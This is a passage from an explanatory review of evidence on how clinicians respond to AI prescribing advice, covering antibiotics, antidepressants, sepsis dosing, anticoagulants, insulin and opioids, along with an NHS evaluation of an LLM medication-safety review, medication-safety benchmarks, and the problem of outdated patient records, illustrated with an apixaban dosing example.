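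Advice to use a narrower antibiotic has had better results. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials in hospitalised adults who were not critically ill. Hospitals that added a package of measures built around prompts in the ordering software used extended-spectrum antibiotics, which act against a wider range of bacteria, on 28.4% fewer days for pneumonia and 17.4% fewer for urinary infection. The trials found no significant differences in safety. Such prompts may be easier to accept than a result suggesting that the patient needs no antibiotic, because the doctor still treats the infection. The trials tested whole packages, so they do not show how often doctors followed an individual prompt.

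*Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, a 2026 review of hospital studies, concludes that research on AI for prescribing antibiotics has not established a benefit to patients. Lower antibiotic use does not by itself show that patients' health has improved.

### Antidepressants

A doctor prescribing an antidepressant has little to check an AI recommendation against, either before or after treatment starts. No calculation can tell her beforehand which drug will work, and *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records* notes that the effect may not be evident for 4 to 12 weeks. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* puts response rates under the usual trial and error at about 42% to 53%, so even a well-chosen drug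 often fails.

A doctor can therefore learn very little about the quality of the advice from one patient's outcome. Suppose a drug chosen on good advice worked for 53% of patients and one chosen on poor advice for 42%. A doctor who initially saw a 50% chance that the advice was good would still put it at 45% after the drug failed. A study would need about 320 patients treated on each kind of advice to reliably detect the difference between 53% and 42%.

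The right drug also depends on the patient's preferences. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, gave physicians realistic but invented predictions for a woman with moderate depression. Sertraline had a 46% chance of remission and a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, compared with 39% and 5% for bupropion. An AI could estimate all four numbers correctly and still recommend the wrong drug for her, because it lacks information about how she would weigh a better chance of remission against the side effect.

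An earlier experiment, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), measured how physicians respond to right and wrong advice on this choice. The researchers showed 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 written cases each. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 came with a simulated AI recommendation, which was wrong in a third of them. Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians' score was the rating of the drug they chose.

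| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation, worth 1 if followed | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, worth 0 if followed | 0.299 |

Correct advice raised the clinicians' average score by only about 4% of the gap between their unaided score and a perfect one, and this rise could be due to chance. Wrong advice lowered the average significantly, by 16% of the unaided score. The same clinicians therefore both under-relied and over-relied on the advice, but under-reliance was the much larger error, because following every recommendation would have given a score of 0.667.

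That comparison assumes the experts were right. The unaided score of 0.357 may mean that the clinicians chose badly or that experienced psychiatrists disagree about antidepressants. The researchers presented each recommendation as the work of a different AI model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

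### Advice to treat and advice to wait

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, asked whether it matters what the AI recommends. Each of 420 US primary care physicians read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physician first judged whether she was a good candidate for a common type of antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for referral to a formal assessment. The researchers then described an AI tool, briefly or at length, and gave the physician a randomly chosen recommendation, either to go ahead with the treatment or referral or to hold off for now.

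Two-thirds of the physicians who had first been against treatment or referral changed their minds when the AI recommended it. Only 21.6% of those who had been in favour changed their minds when it recommended against. Some physicians also changed their answer when the AI agreed with them, so a fairer comparison would account for those changes.

| First judgment | Changed when the AI disagreed | Changed when the AI agreed | Difference |
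|---|---|---|---|
| Against treatment or referral | 66.7% | 18.2% | 48.5 points |
| For treatment or referral | 21.6% | 4.6% | 17.0 points |

Some of the changes in physicians' answers may have come from differences between the questions. Physicians first rated how strongly they agreed that the patient was a good candidate, and at the end they answered yes or no on whether to prescribe or refer. A physician with mild doubts at the start could answer yes at the end without having changed her view. Subtracting the changes that occurred when the AI agreed with the physician removes some of this effect. After that subtraction, advice to act still had nearly three times the influence of advice to hold back.

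Ryan and colleagues think physicians may feel more exposed to blame if they decline something an AI has explicitly recommended. But their design allows another explanation, because the recommendation to treat always came with higher certainty than the recommendation not to treat. Physicians may have given more weight to the more certain advice, which would have been sensible. The experiment also had no correct answer, so it measured the AI's influence and not whether reliance was appropriate.

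Physicians' own reports did not reliably show how much the AI influenced them. Of those who had been against treatment and received advice to treat, 66.7% changed their decision, but only about 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. Kleinerman and colleagues found the opposite discrepancy. When their 22 physicians could use sliders to weight each side effect, 59% said the tool had changed their choice, but the software recorded a change in only 33% of the cases with a recorded first choice.

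That pilot, which used data from 2022, compared three ways of presenting the same predictions. Physicians changed their first choice of drug in 33.3% of cases (about six prescriptions) with the sliders, 26.3% (about five) with the bare probabilities and 15.8% (about three) with a ranking based on weights that senior psychiatrists had fixed. With so few changes, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the physicians clearly rated the sliders as more useful. One psychiatrist objected to the fixed weights because balancing outcomes was "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing".

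### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors in intensive care treat this with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A monitor shows within minutes whether the pressure has risen. But a higher pressure doesn't mean the dose was the best one, and researchers still don't know which doses give a particular patient the best chance of survival. So a doctor can quickly recognise a grossly wrong dose but has no standard for judging a moderately wrong one.

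In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw some cases without help, some with doses other doctors had chosen, and some with doses an AI suggested, either alone or with a simple explanation. When doctors saw the AI's doses, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those given to the same patients without help. Vasopressor doses also differed significantly. Adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence, and doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed it. When doctors saw other doctors' doses, the difference in fluid prescriptions was 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. However, the other doctors'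 doses also differed in size from the AI's, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the source.

Doctors agreed with each other more when the suggested dose was lower than they would usually give and less when it was higher, presumably because some accepted the advice to give more while others resisted it. Because there was no agreed right dose, Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much the AI changed doctors' prescribing but not whether it improved it.

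Sorting clinicians' responses into acceptance and rejection is also too crude. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians making decisions about real patient cases with AI recommendations. The clinicians sometimes ignored or trusted the AI, but often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call "negotiation". For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluid now and wait an hour before raising the vasopressor.

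The closest test of whether doctors catch dangerous advice took place in a mock intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 physicians each examine six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses, saw the AI's doses and chose again. Two of the six AI recommendations were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low. The physicians then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

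The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% if we also count cases in which they asked for a senior opinion and assume the senior doctor would have caught the error. But they would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. In the checking rule, d was therefore about 0.83 and f about 0.29. If 5% of an AI's recommendations were unsafe and physicians responded in the same way, only about 13% of the doses they stopped would be unsafe. Some refusals of safe doses might do no harm, since "safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and the physician's own dose may have been just as good.

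Refusing a dose does not free a doctor from its influence. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each physician's own dose moved towards the AI's:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

Suppose a physician first chooses 0.1 units of a vasopressor, sees the AI recommend 0.5 and settles on 0.2. She has refused the AI's dose but moved a quarter of the way towards it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this shift between safe and unsafe recommendations. A hospital that counted only refusals would miss any such shift.

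The physicians' task was probably easier in the simulation than it would be on a real ward. They had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool in live patient care, and they formed their own view before seeing its advice. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so they seem to have recognised the extreme doses from what they already knew. Smaller errors would be harder to recognise this way.

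### Anticoagulants and insulin

Dosing advice is easier to check for insulin and warfarin than for apixaban. A blood glucose reading shows insulin's effect within hours, though a dangerously low reading means harm has already begun. A clotting test shows over several days whether a warfarin dose is too high or too low, often before the patient bleeds. Doctors don't routinely use such a test for apixaban, so the 81-year-old woman's doctor has to catch a wrong dose beforehand by recalculating it.

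The evidence on what clinicians do with such advice is much less direct. The Philadelphia trial of a near-blocking alert was about whether to give warfarin with an interacting antibiotic, not how much warfarin to give, so it does not show how often clinicians follow dosing advice for anticoagulants or insulin, or how their patients fare when they do.

An acceptance rate alone would not answer that question for insulin, because a nurse or doctor who gives less than the software recommends may know that the patient has just refused lunch. A useful study would record the recommended dose, the dose the patient received, the reason for any change and the glucose readings that followed. Insulin suits such a study better than apixaban because researchers could learn the result the same day instead of waiting for strokes and bleeds.

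### Opioids

Clinicians were right to reject the advice in the best-known case involving opioids, the alerts that Purdue paid Practice Fusion to create. In experiments, researchers usually scatter planted errors among sound recommendations, and a doctor can find them by looking closely at each patient. A sponsored alert, by contrast, pushes every prescription in the same direction. A doctor would not detect this by checking that the software has the right patient, pain score and medicine list, because all of these could be correct. The doctor would have to compare the recommendation with guidance from a source that did not gain from the sale.

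A doctor who had found the software's allergy warnings accurate might reasonably trust its alert about pain too, although the error rate of one can't be inferred from the error rate of the other. Knowing who had paid for the pain alert would have helped her more than knowing the software's overall accuracy.

The case does not show how much doctors relied on the alerts, because the 230 million figure counts the alerts displayed, not the prescriptions that followed. It also does not justify rejecting all software advice on opioids. An opioid can fatally slow a patient's breathing within hours, especially when taken with a sedative, so it would be dangerous for a doctor to dismiss a warning about that combination because of the Purdue alerts.

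### Comparing the classes

None of these studies directly compares classes of drug. A fair comparison would give the same clinicians equally accurate advice on an antibiotic, an antidepressant and an anticoagulant, for example, with errors of similar seriousness. The existing experiments differ in the accuracy of the advice, the clinicians' experience, whether they answered before seeing the advice and what the researchers measured. The Danish figure of 34% is the share of physicians who mostly ignored the AI, while the intensive care figure of 83% is the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped, so they can't be used to rank antibiotics against vasopressors. Ryan and colleagues came closest to varying the decision within one design, and found that it made no difference whether the AI's advice concerned an antidepressant or an ADHD referral.

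Clinicians' reliance on advice may depend as much on what it recommends as on the class of drug. UK hospital clinicians moved towards keeping patients on a drip, Danish physicians discounted results that weighed against giving an antibiotic, and US physicians were more likely to follow advice to treat than advice to wait. In all three experiments, clinicians leaned towards the option that would probably feel safer for the individual patient. But each result has another possible explanation, and the trials of prompts for narrower antibiotics show that hospitals can get doctors to use less of a treatment as well as more.

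The table combines the experimental results with general knowledge about the drugs.

| Class | Ease of verifying advice | Speed of harm from a wrong choice | Observed reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Hard at first; a urine culture takes two to four days | Days for an untreated infection; months or years for resistance | A third of Danish physicians mostly ignored the AI; UK clinicians often resisted wrong advice |
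| Antidepressants | Hard before treatment and for weeks afterwards | Days to weeks for side effects; weeks to months for ineffective treatment | Correct advice helped little and wrong advice did harm; advice to treat had more influence than advice to wait |
| Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | Easy for extreme doses, hard for moderate errors | Minutes to hours | Doctors moved towards the AI's doses; they stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones |
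| Anticoagulants | Fairly easy to recalculate a dose; later feedback is good for warfarin and poor for apixaban | Days to years, and sudden when it comes | No rate for dosing advice; clinicians gave up 57.2% of orders after a near-blocking warfarin alert |
| Insulin | Fairly easy, with feedback within hours | Hours | No rate for dosing advice |
| Opioids | Needs an independent source if the advice may be biased | Hours for an overdose; weeks or longer for dependence | No rate; rejecting the sponsored alerts was right |

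## How patient risk and complexity change the judgment

The right dose of apixaban is easier to find for a fit 60-year-old than for an 81-year-old woman. As a patient becomes sicker or takes more medicines, the AI may make more mistakes because standard advice fits the patient less well. The clinician may also find those mistakes harder to spot among so many facts, and each mistake may do more damage because a frail patient recovers less easily from a bleed or a fall.

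The checking rule shows how these changes combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a wrong apixaban dose rose from 5% to 10%, the harm from a wrong dose rose from 60 units to 90, and a careful check caught 40% of errors instead of 70%. Checking would then be more worthwhile, because it would prevent 3.6 units of harm per prescription instead of 2.1. But the errors it missed would cause 5.4 units of harm per prescription instead of 0.9.

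### A medication review of 277 NHS patients

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* provides the most detailed evidence on how an AI's errors vary with the patient. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that a hospital can run on its own computers. They gave it the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, and asked it to find medication problems that needed action and recommend what to do. The model had no drug reference. The records contained only coded entries, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, without the doctors' written notes.

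The researchers chose 300 patients to cover a wide range of risk. A hundred had a known prescribing hazard, such as a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma. Another hundred resembled them in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their general practice, but had no known hazard. The last hundred were randomly selected patients without a hazard, half of whom the system had flagged. The researchers excluded 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, and an experienced clinician assessed the system's output for the remaining 277.

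| Measure | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among patients with a problem (sensitivity) | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Not flagged, among patients without a problem (specificity) | 59 of 71 | 83.1% |
| All problems correctly identified, among patients with a problem | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| All problems and the proposed action correct, among patients with a problem | 71 of 206 | 34.5% |
| Fully correct output, among all patients | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

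The system was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying the right response. It got everything right for 46.9% of patients, but including the 59 patients who needed no intervention raises that figure. Among patients with a real problem, it got everything right only about a third of the time.

For 57 of the 85 patients whose problems the system did not identify entirely correctly, it raised a mixture of real and mistaken concerns. For the other 28, all its concerns were valid but it missed something else. A doctor would therefore make a mistake by either accepting or rejecting one of these reviews as a whole.

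### Why the system failed

The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 (14%) were errors of fact. In three cases, for example, the system misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of a common angina drug, as containing an anti-clotting drug, as a blood-pressure drug and as an opioid. The other 153 (86%) were failures to apply knowledge to the patient's situation:

- In 51, the system was too confident, usually recommending a change before finding out enough.
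- In 49, it applied a guideline without allowing for the individual patient.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British healthcare works in practice.
- In 23, it had the right aim but chose an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping a drug at once when the patient needed to reduce the dose gradually.

One patient was a frail woman of 80 with heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The system recommended restarting all four. That might have been good advice for a younger, stronger patient with the same diagnoses, but the reviewer thought it was appropriate to stop the drugs for someone nearing the end of life.

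The researchers had tried to prevent this mistake by telling the model in its instructions that preventive drugs in very frail patients did not require intervention. They also explained that two prescriptions for the same drug often combine to make one dose, yet the model advised a patient taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril to stop the smaller one. Adding a rule to a model's instructions evidently doesn't ensure that the model will apply it.

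Other instructions may have encouraged overconfidence. They required a specific action, ruled out vague advice to "consider" a change, and gave the model no way to request more information. A system that could do so, or consult a specialist, might have avoided some of the 51 overconfidence failures.

The apixaban errors show how a single detail can change which dose is correct. A 68-year-old man taking the full dose had raised blood creatinine, which suggests reduced kidney function. The system recommended a lower dose, but guidelines call for this only if the patient is also over 80 or weighs less than 60 kg. The same creatinine result would justify the lower dose for the 81-year-old woman. A doctor who had seen the system correctly reduce her dose could easily accept the same advice for the man.

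A clinician judged that most of the failures would probably have caused little or no harm if someone had carried out the recommendations without further review. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the system advised a woman to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, without establishing whether she needed it to control her heart rate. The clinician expected none of the failures to cause a death.

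About 14 failures therefore carried a risk of moderate or severe harm, or at most one for every 20 patients reviewed. These are predictions about changes to long-term medicines, where someone often has time to notice a mistake, so they are weak evidence about emergency prescribing. They also cover all the failures together, so they don't show whether errors would do more harm to the frailest patients.

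### How well complexity predicts an error

Each output had a score from 0 to 1, based on the clinician's assessments. The average was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. These three characteristics tend to occur together, and none had a clear effect of its own once the researchers accounted for the other two. The researchers therefore treat them as signs of a single underlying complexity.

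The decline may be partly because patients on few medicines are presumably more likely to have no prescribing problem. For patients without one, the system only had to recognise that nothing needed changing.

Age, medicines and conditions together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Complexity can therefore help a clinic decide where to concentrate its checks, but it poorly predicts whether the advice for a particular patient is wrong. A clinic that checked only patients on 15 or more medicines would miss many errors in simpler cases. Some errors may be impossible to predict from the patient, because the system often gave different answers to the same record. When the researchers ran it ten times per patient, its output quality was highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

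Fixed rules also did not always suit a patient's circumstances. Among 73 patients who matched a rule for a prescribing hazard, the clinician judged that the hazard needed no action in 22. But the clinician found a different problem in 20 of those 22, so the rules had still identified patients who needed a review.

### Results with newer models

The model in the NHS study is more than a year old, and evidence on newer models comes mainly from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with agreed answers. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 467 questions about drug safety. Some questions described a fixed patient. Others came from cases where the researchers had changed a fact such as age, pregnancy, kidney function or a diagnosis, so that a safety rule started or stopped applying.

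Every model did worse on the changed cases than on the fixed ones, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 45.1%. The model from the NHS study fell from 79.6% to 56.8%. The best performer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 87.7% to 69.9% and answered both versions of a case correctly only 48.3% of the time.

Many models kept a warning even when the patient's details removed the reason for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 62.0% of cases where those details triggered a risk, but in only 35.3% where they removed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well in both kinds of case. Models sometimes mentioned the changed fact in their reasoning but still gave the old answer. Warnings that don't apply to the patient could add to alert fatigue.

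The test format may exaggerate the problem. When a warning no longer applies, the correct choice can be "None of the above", and language models tend not to choose that option. The NHS study cites an earlier experiment in which researchers rewrote medical exam questions to make "None of the above" correct. In one example, accuracy fell from 85% to 60%.

Long records are hard for AI models to use even when the necessary facts are in them. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 questions built from the records of 584 hospital patients. Each question listed the medicines a doctor had prescribed at a given point, with their doses and routes, alongside five plausible wrong choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best among 16 models, but it selected exactly the right set in only 46.1% of cases. This standard is strict because one missing medicine makes the whole answer wrong, and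 the doctor's choice was not necessarily the only good one.

Models performed worse late in a hospital stay, when the record was longer. Even leading models sometimes overlooked patient information stated in the record or failed to draw the right clinical conclusion from it. A doctor checking a model's advice would have to read the same long record to find a fact the model missed.

### Children, pregnancy, kidney failure and rare disease

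Some patients are difficult for AI because it has few similar cases to learn from. Drug trials often exclude children, pregnant women and people with severe kidney disease, so guidelines and research articles contain less information about them. Models trained on hospital records have the same problem with rare diseases.

A model for treating sepsis shows how this can produce bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which chooses among 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It searches past records for the 100 cases most like the current patient, groups them by treatment and recommends the one with the lowest death rate.

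If doctors had used all 12 treatments equally often, each group would contain about eight patients. Suppose that 20% of patients died whichever treatment they received. Each group would have about a 17% chance of having no deaths, and the chance of this happening in at least one of the 12 groups would be 89%. The system would then recommend a treatment whose patients had all survived by chance. This example is extreme, because doctors usually favour a few treatments, but it shows why advice becomes less reliable when many options are in use. For a patient with a rare disease, even the 100 closest cases may not be very similar.

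Direct evidence on prescribing for these groups is limited. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* compared five general-purpose models on prescription review, using test items from a Chinese question bank for pharmacists. The models were good at spotting unsuitable dosage forms and routes but notably weak on complex prescriptions for children and cancer patients.

Training a model on medical material doesn't obviously solve the problem. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, medical models averaged 38.3% on the changed cases and general models averaged 45.5%, although the two groups also differed in size and age. Clinicians may have the same gaps as the AI. A family doctor who rarely prescribes for pregnant women is less able to check the AI's advice about them, and that advice is also more likely to be wrong.

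### Whether clinicians can find the errors

The NHS reviewer was an expert whose only task was to assess the system, but the system may still have influenced the reviewer's judgment. The reviewer agreed with the system about whether a patient needed action in 265 of 277 cases (95.7%), which is more often than we would expect from the system's own consistency.

On repeated runs, the system flagged patients it had initially flagged 96.4% of the time, but it left initially unflagged patients unflagged only 62.9% of the time. If the reviewer had judged every patient independently, the particular run that the reviewer saw should have matched those judgments about as often as any other run. The researchers used the repeat rates to estimate how often another run would match:

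(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) ÷ 277 = 87.8%

They attribute the gap of 7.9 percentage points to anchoring, the influence of an answer that a person has already seen. The true gap may be larger, because the calculation applies the 62.9% to all 71 patients without a problem, including 12 whom the system had flagged and would nearly always flag again. Treating those 12 separately lowers the expected agreement to about 85%.

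Anchoring on the system's output may have misled the reviewer, or it may have helped the reviewer notice real problems they would otherwise have overlooked. The calculation cannot distinguish the two. The 59 patients whom the system did not flag are more worrying. The reviewer found no problems in any of them, but another run would have flagged about 22. If all 22 had real problems, the system's sensitivity would be about 90%, not 100%, and the reviewer would have made 22 omission errors. Because the study had only one reviewer and no written notes, it cannot show how many of the 22 had real problems.

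Experiments with planted errors avoid this uncertainty because the researchers know which errors the cases contain. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) put 91 prescribing errors into 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties. The typical patient had 13 medication orders. Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed some cases alone and others with suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. An answer counted only if it identified the problem and proposed an acceptable action.

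| Errors found | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors able to cause serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |

The improvement was greatest for errors that could cause serious harm, but it is far from certain. The expert panel rated only 29 errors as that serious, so the difference between pharmacists working alone and with the model is about six errors. The overall differences between the three ways of working were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A later study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, nevertheless cites the trial as showing that the combination did "significantly" better than either alone, and wrongly describes the pharmacists as physicians.

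Pharmacists found 43% of dosing errors with the model's help and 52% without it. The difference could be chance, or the pharmacists may have accepted wrong doses because the model did not flag them. Ong and colleagues did not record what the pharmacists thought before seeing the suggestions, so the cause is unclear. For a drug like apixaban, where the dose is often the main question, finding more errors overall would matter little if pharmacists missed more dosing errors.

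Ong and colleagues found no significant link between the complexity of a patient's medicines and the share of errors detected. For pharmacists working alone, the correlation was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.18), which does not rule out a noticeable decline in detection as complexity rises. Nearly all the cases were complex, so the study was a weak test of whether errors are easier to find in simple ones.

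### Whether reliance changes with the patient

A patient can be severely ill without being complex. Sivaraman and colleagues used a score based on survival and changes in organ function to compare their sepsis system's choices with the decisions doctors had made for 6,928 past patients. A positive number in the table means the AI's choices appeared better than the doctors'.

| Patients | AI's advantage over doctors | Difference from less complex or less severe patients |
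|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight body systems or types of test | −2.98 | −6.00 |
| Very different treatments all plausible | −1.43 | −4.83 |
| Many treatments plausible | −1.70 | −4.78 (not significant) |
| Severe organ failure | 2.37 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The AI's advantage disappeared in complex patients, although it was not significantly worse than the doctors in any group. Severe illness alone made little difference to its advantage. A clinic that checked the AI's advice only for the sickest patients could therefore miss those for whom it is least reliable. Clinicians in the team's earlier interviews had most wanted help with complex cases.

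The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians between four and six complex cases each. Five sepsis specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without AI, physicians chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time. Those shown a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, even though always following the recommendations would have led to one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and two other ways of presenting the advice did no better than no advice.

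Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen it, and the increase was similar whether the advice was good or poor. But when the advice was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, for example by giving the recommended fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These treatments were often among the best.

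Moving part of the way towards poor advice helped these physicians because a better treatment lay nearby. The same habit could do harm if the advice led away from better treatment, as a recommendation for an unsafe dose might. Thinking harder about the patient might also have helped, but only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them do so.

Every case in the experiment was complex, so it cannot show whether physicians would have relied on the AI differently in simple cases. Lyell and colleagues varied complexity in their experiment with medical students, but the result was inconclusive. Doctors adjust their own decisions to severity; for example, their thresholds for treating tuberculosis were very different for stable and unstable patients. Whether they also adjust how much they rely on AI is largely untested.

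An experiment on this question would need to change the patient while keeping the error the same. Researchers could record the apixaban dose each doctor chooses for a fit patient and for a frail one with many illnesses, then show the doctor the same wrong recommendation for both. They would also need to include correct recommendations for both patients, because a doctor who rejected all advice for the frail patient would appear more careful without being better at finding errors.

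## Judging whether the record describes the patient today

A doctor can allow for a patient's age, illnesses and other medicines only if the record describes them as they are now. Record currency is the extent to which a record's contents are still true of the patient. Records go out of date in ordinary ways. A specialist stops a drug but nobody takes it off the list. Another clinic starts a drug, or the patient buys painkillers without a prescription, and nobody adds them. An illness clears up but stays among the patient's current problems, a doctor copies last month's note into this month's, and an old weight stays in the record until someone weighs the patient again.

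### One old weight and the dose of apixaban

The April 2025 US label for apixaban, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives the usual dose for preventing strokes in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation (the kind without certain serious valve problems) as 5 mg twice daily. It halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria based on age, weight and blood creatinine.

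The 81-year-old woman's record lists a weight of 64 kg from 14 months ago and a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Today she weighs 58 kg.

| Criterion | From the record | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | Met (81) | Met (81) |
| Weighs 60 kg or less | Not met (64 kg) | Met (58 kg) |
| Creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more | Not met (1.3) | Not met (1.3, if unchanged) |
| Recommended dose | 5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg twice daily |

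An AI that correctly read the record and applied the label would recommend twice the dose she should have. If she had been taking 5 mg all along and had lost the weight steadily, her dose would have been too high for nearly five months.

The old weight would also distort advice about other drugs. Some antifungal drugs, such as itraconazole, strongly block the body's means of clearing apixaban. The label says to halve the apixaban dose while the patient takes one of these antifungals if she is on 5 mg, and to avoid the combination if she is already on 2.5 mg. With the old weight, the software would advise halving the dose, whereas with today's weight it should advise against the antifungal.

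The age of an entry matters more when the value is close to a threshold. If her recorded weight had been 85 kg, its being 14 months old would hardly matter, because she would have had to lose 25 kg to change the dose. The creatinine is only 0.2 below its threshold, so its date matters too, but only until someone weighs her. At 58 kg, she meets two criteria whatever her creatinine is. If she had still weighed 64 kg, a new creatinine result of 1.5 would have halved the dose.

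A dose can also become wrong while every entry in the record stays accurate. A 79-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg meets one criterion, and she meets two when she turns 80. Anyone who renews her prescription by copying last year's dose would miss this change.

Weighing the patient is an unusually good check because it rarely leads a doctor to reject sound advice. The checking rule used invented values of 60 units for the harm from a wrong apixaban dose and 0.05 units for the time a check takes. With those values and no false alarms, weighing her is worthwhile if the chance that a new weight would change the dose is more than about one in 1,200. If she were renewing by telephone and had to travel to the clinic, and the trip counted as 1 unit, the chance would have to exceed one in 60.

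### Prescribed, dispensed, taken and still needed

A line on a medication list can stand for four different facts, and doctors and software easily take one for another.

| Fact | Where a doctor can find it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed | Medication list, clinic notes | Whether she collected the drug, and whether someone has since stopped it |
| Dispensed | Pharmacy history | Whether she took it, and what she got elsewhere |
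| Taken | The patient or a carer | Whether she should be taking it |
| Still needed | The reason for the drug and her present condition | Whether anyone has acted on that judgment |

Each mismatch calls for a different response. If the woman collects her apixaban but takes it once a day, the prescription is right and she needs a clearer explanation of how to take it. If she has not collected it for two months, she may have no protection from strokes, although software that reads only the list would count her as treated. If she takes it as prescribed but weighs 58 kg, the dose is wrong even though the first three facts agree.

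*Electronic Err* (Tang, 2004) describes a case in which a patient's medication list no longer matched her cardiologist's plan. A 75-year-old woman with heart disease arrived at an emergency department with chest pain. She could not name some of her medicines or give any of the doses, so the admitting doctor printed the medication list from her clinic's electronic record and ordered the drugs on it. An hour later her heart rate was below 40. Her cardiologist had recently decided to stop one drug that slows the heart, diltiazem, and reduce another, metoprolol, because her heart was already beating too slowly. He had written the plan in his note, but nobody had changed the list. She received 180 mg of diltiazem instead of none, and 100 mg of metoprolol instead of 50. She had also had a heart attack, but her doctors could not tell whether it came before the error or resulted from it.

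The list was wrong because, in many systems, writing an electronic prescription adds the drug automatically, but a doctor who stops a drug or changes its dose has to update the list by hand. Lists therefore tend to keep old entries. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) describes the same gap more than twenty years later. Outpatient notes often record that a doctor started, stopped or paused a drug, but the structured medication history from the same visit may not.

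### How often records are wrong

After the error, a doctor and a nurse at the woman's clinic audited a small random sample of records. Medication lists commonly included drugs that patients no longer received, left out new ones and missed dose changes. Tang also cites research from the 1990s in which electronic lists were 83% correct and 93% complete.

*Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared the general practitioner's, the pharmacist's and the patient's own medication lists for 751 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who took many medicines. The lists differed on at least one medicine for 71.9% of patients, and on 21.8% of all medicines. Of the discrepancies, 34.0% were differences in dose and 32.4% were medicines that only the patient mentioned. The researchers collected the data between 2010 and 2012, so today's rates may differ. They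 did not establish which list was right.

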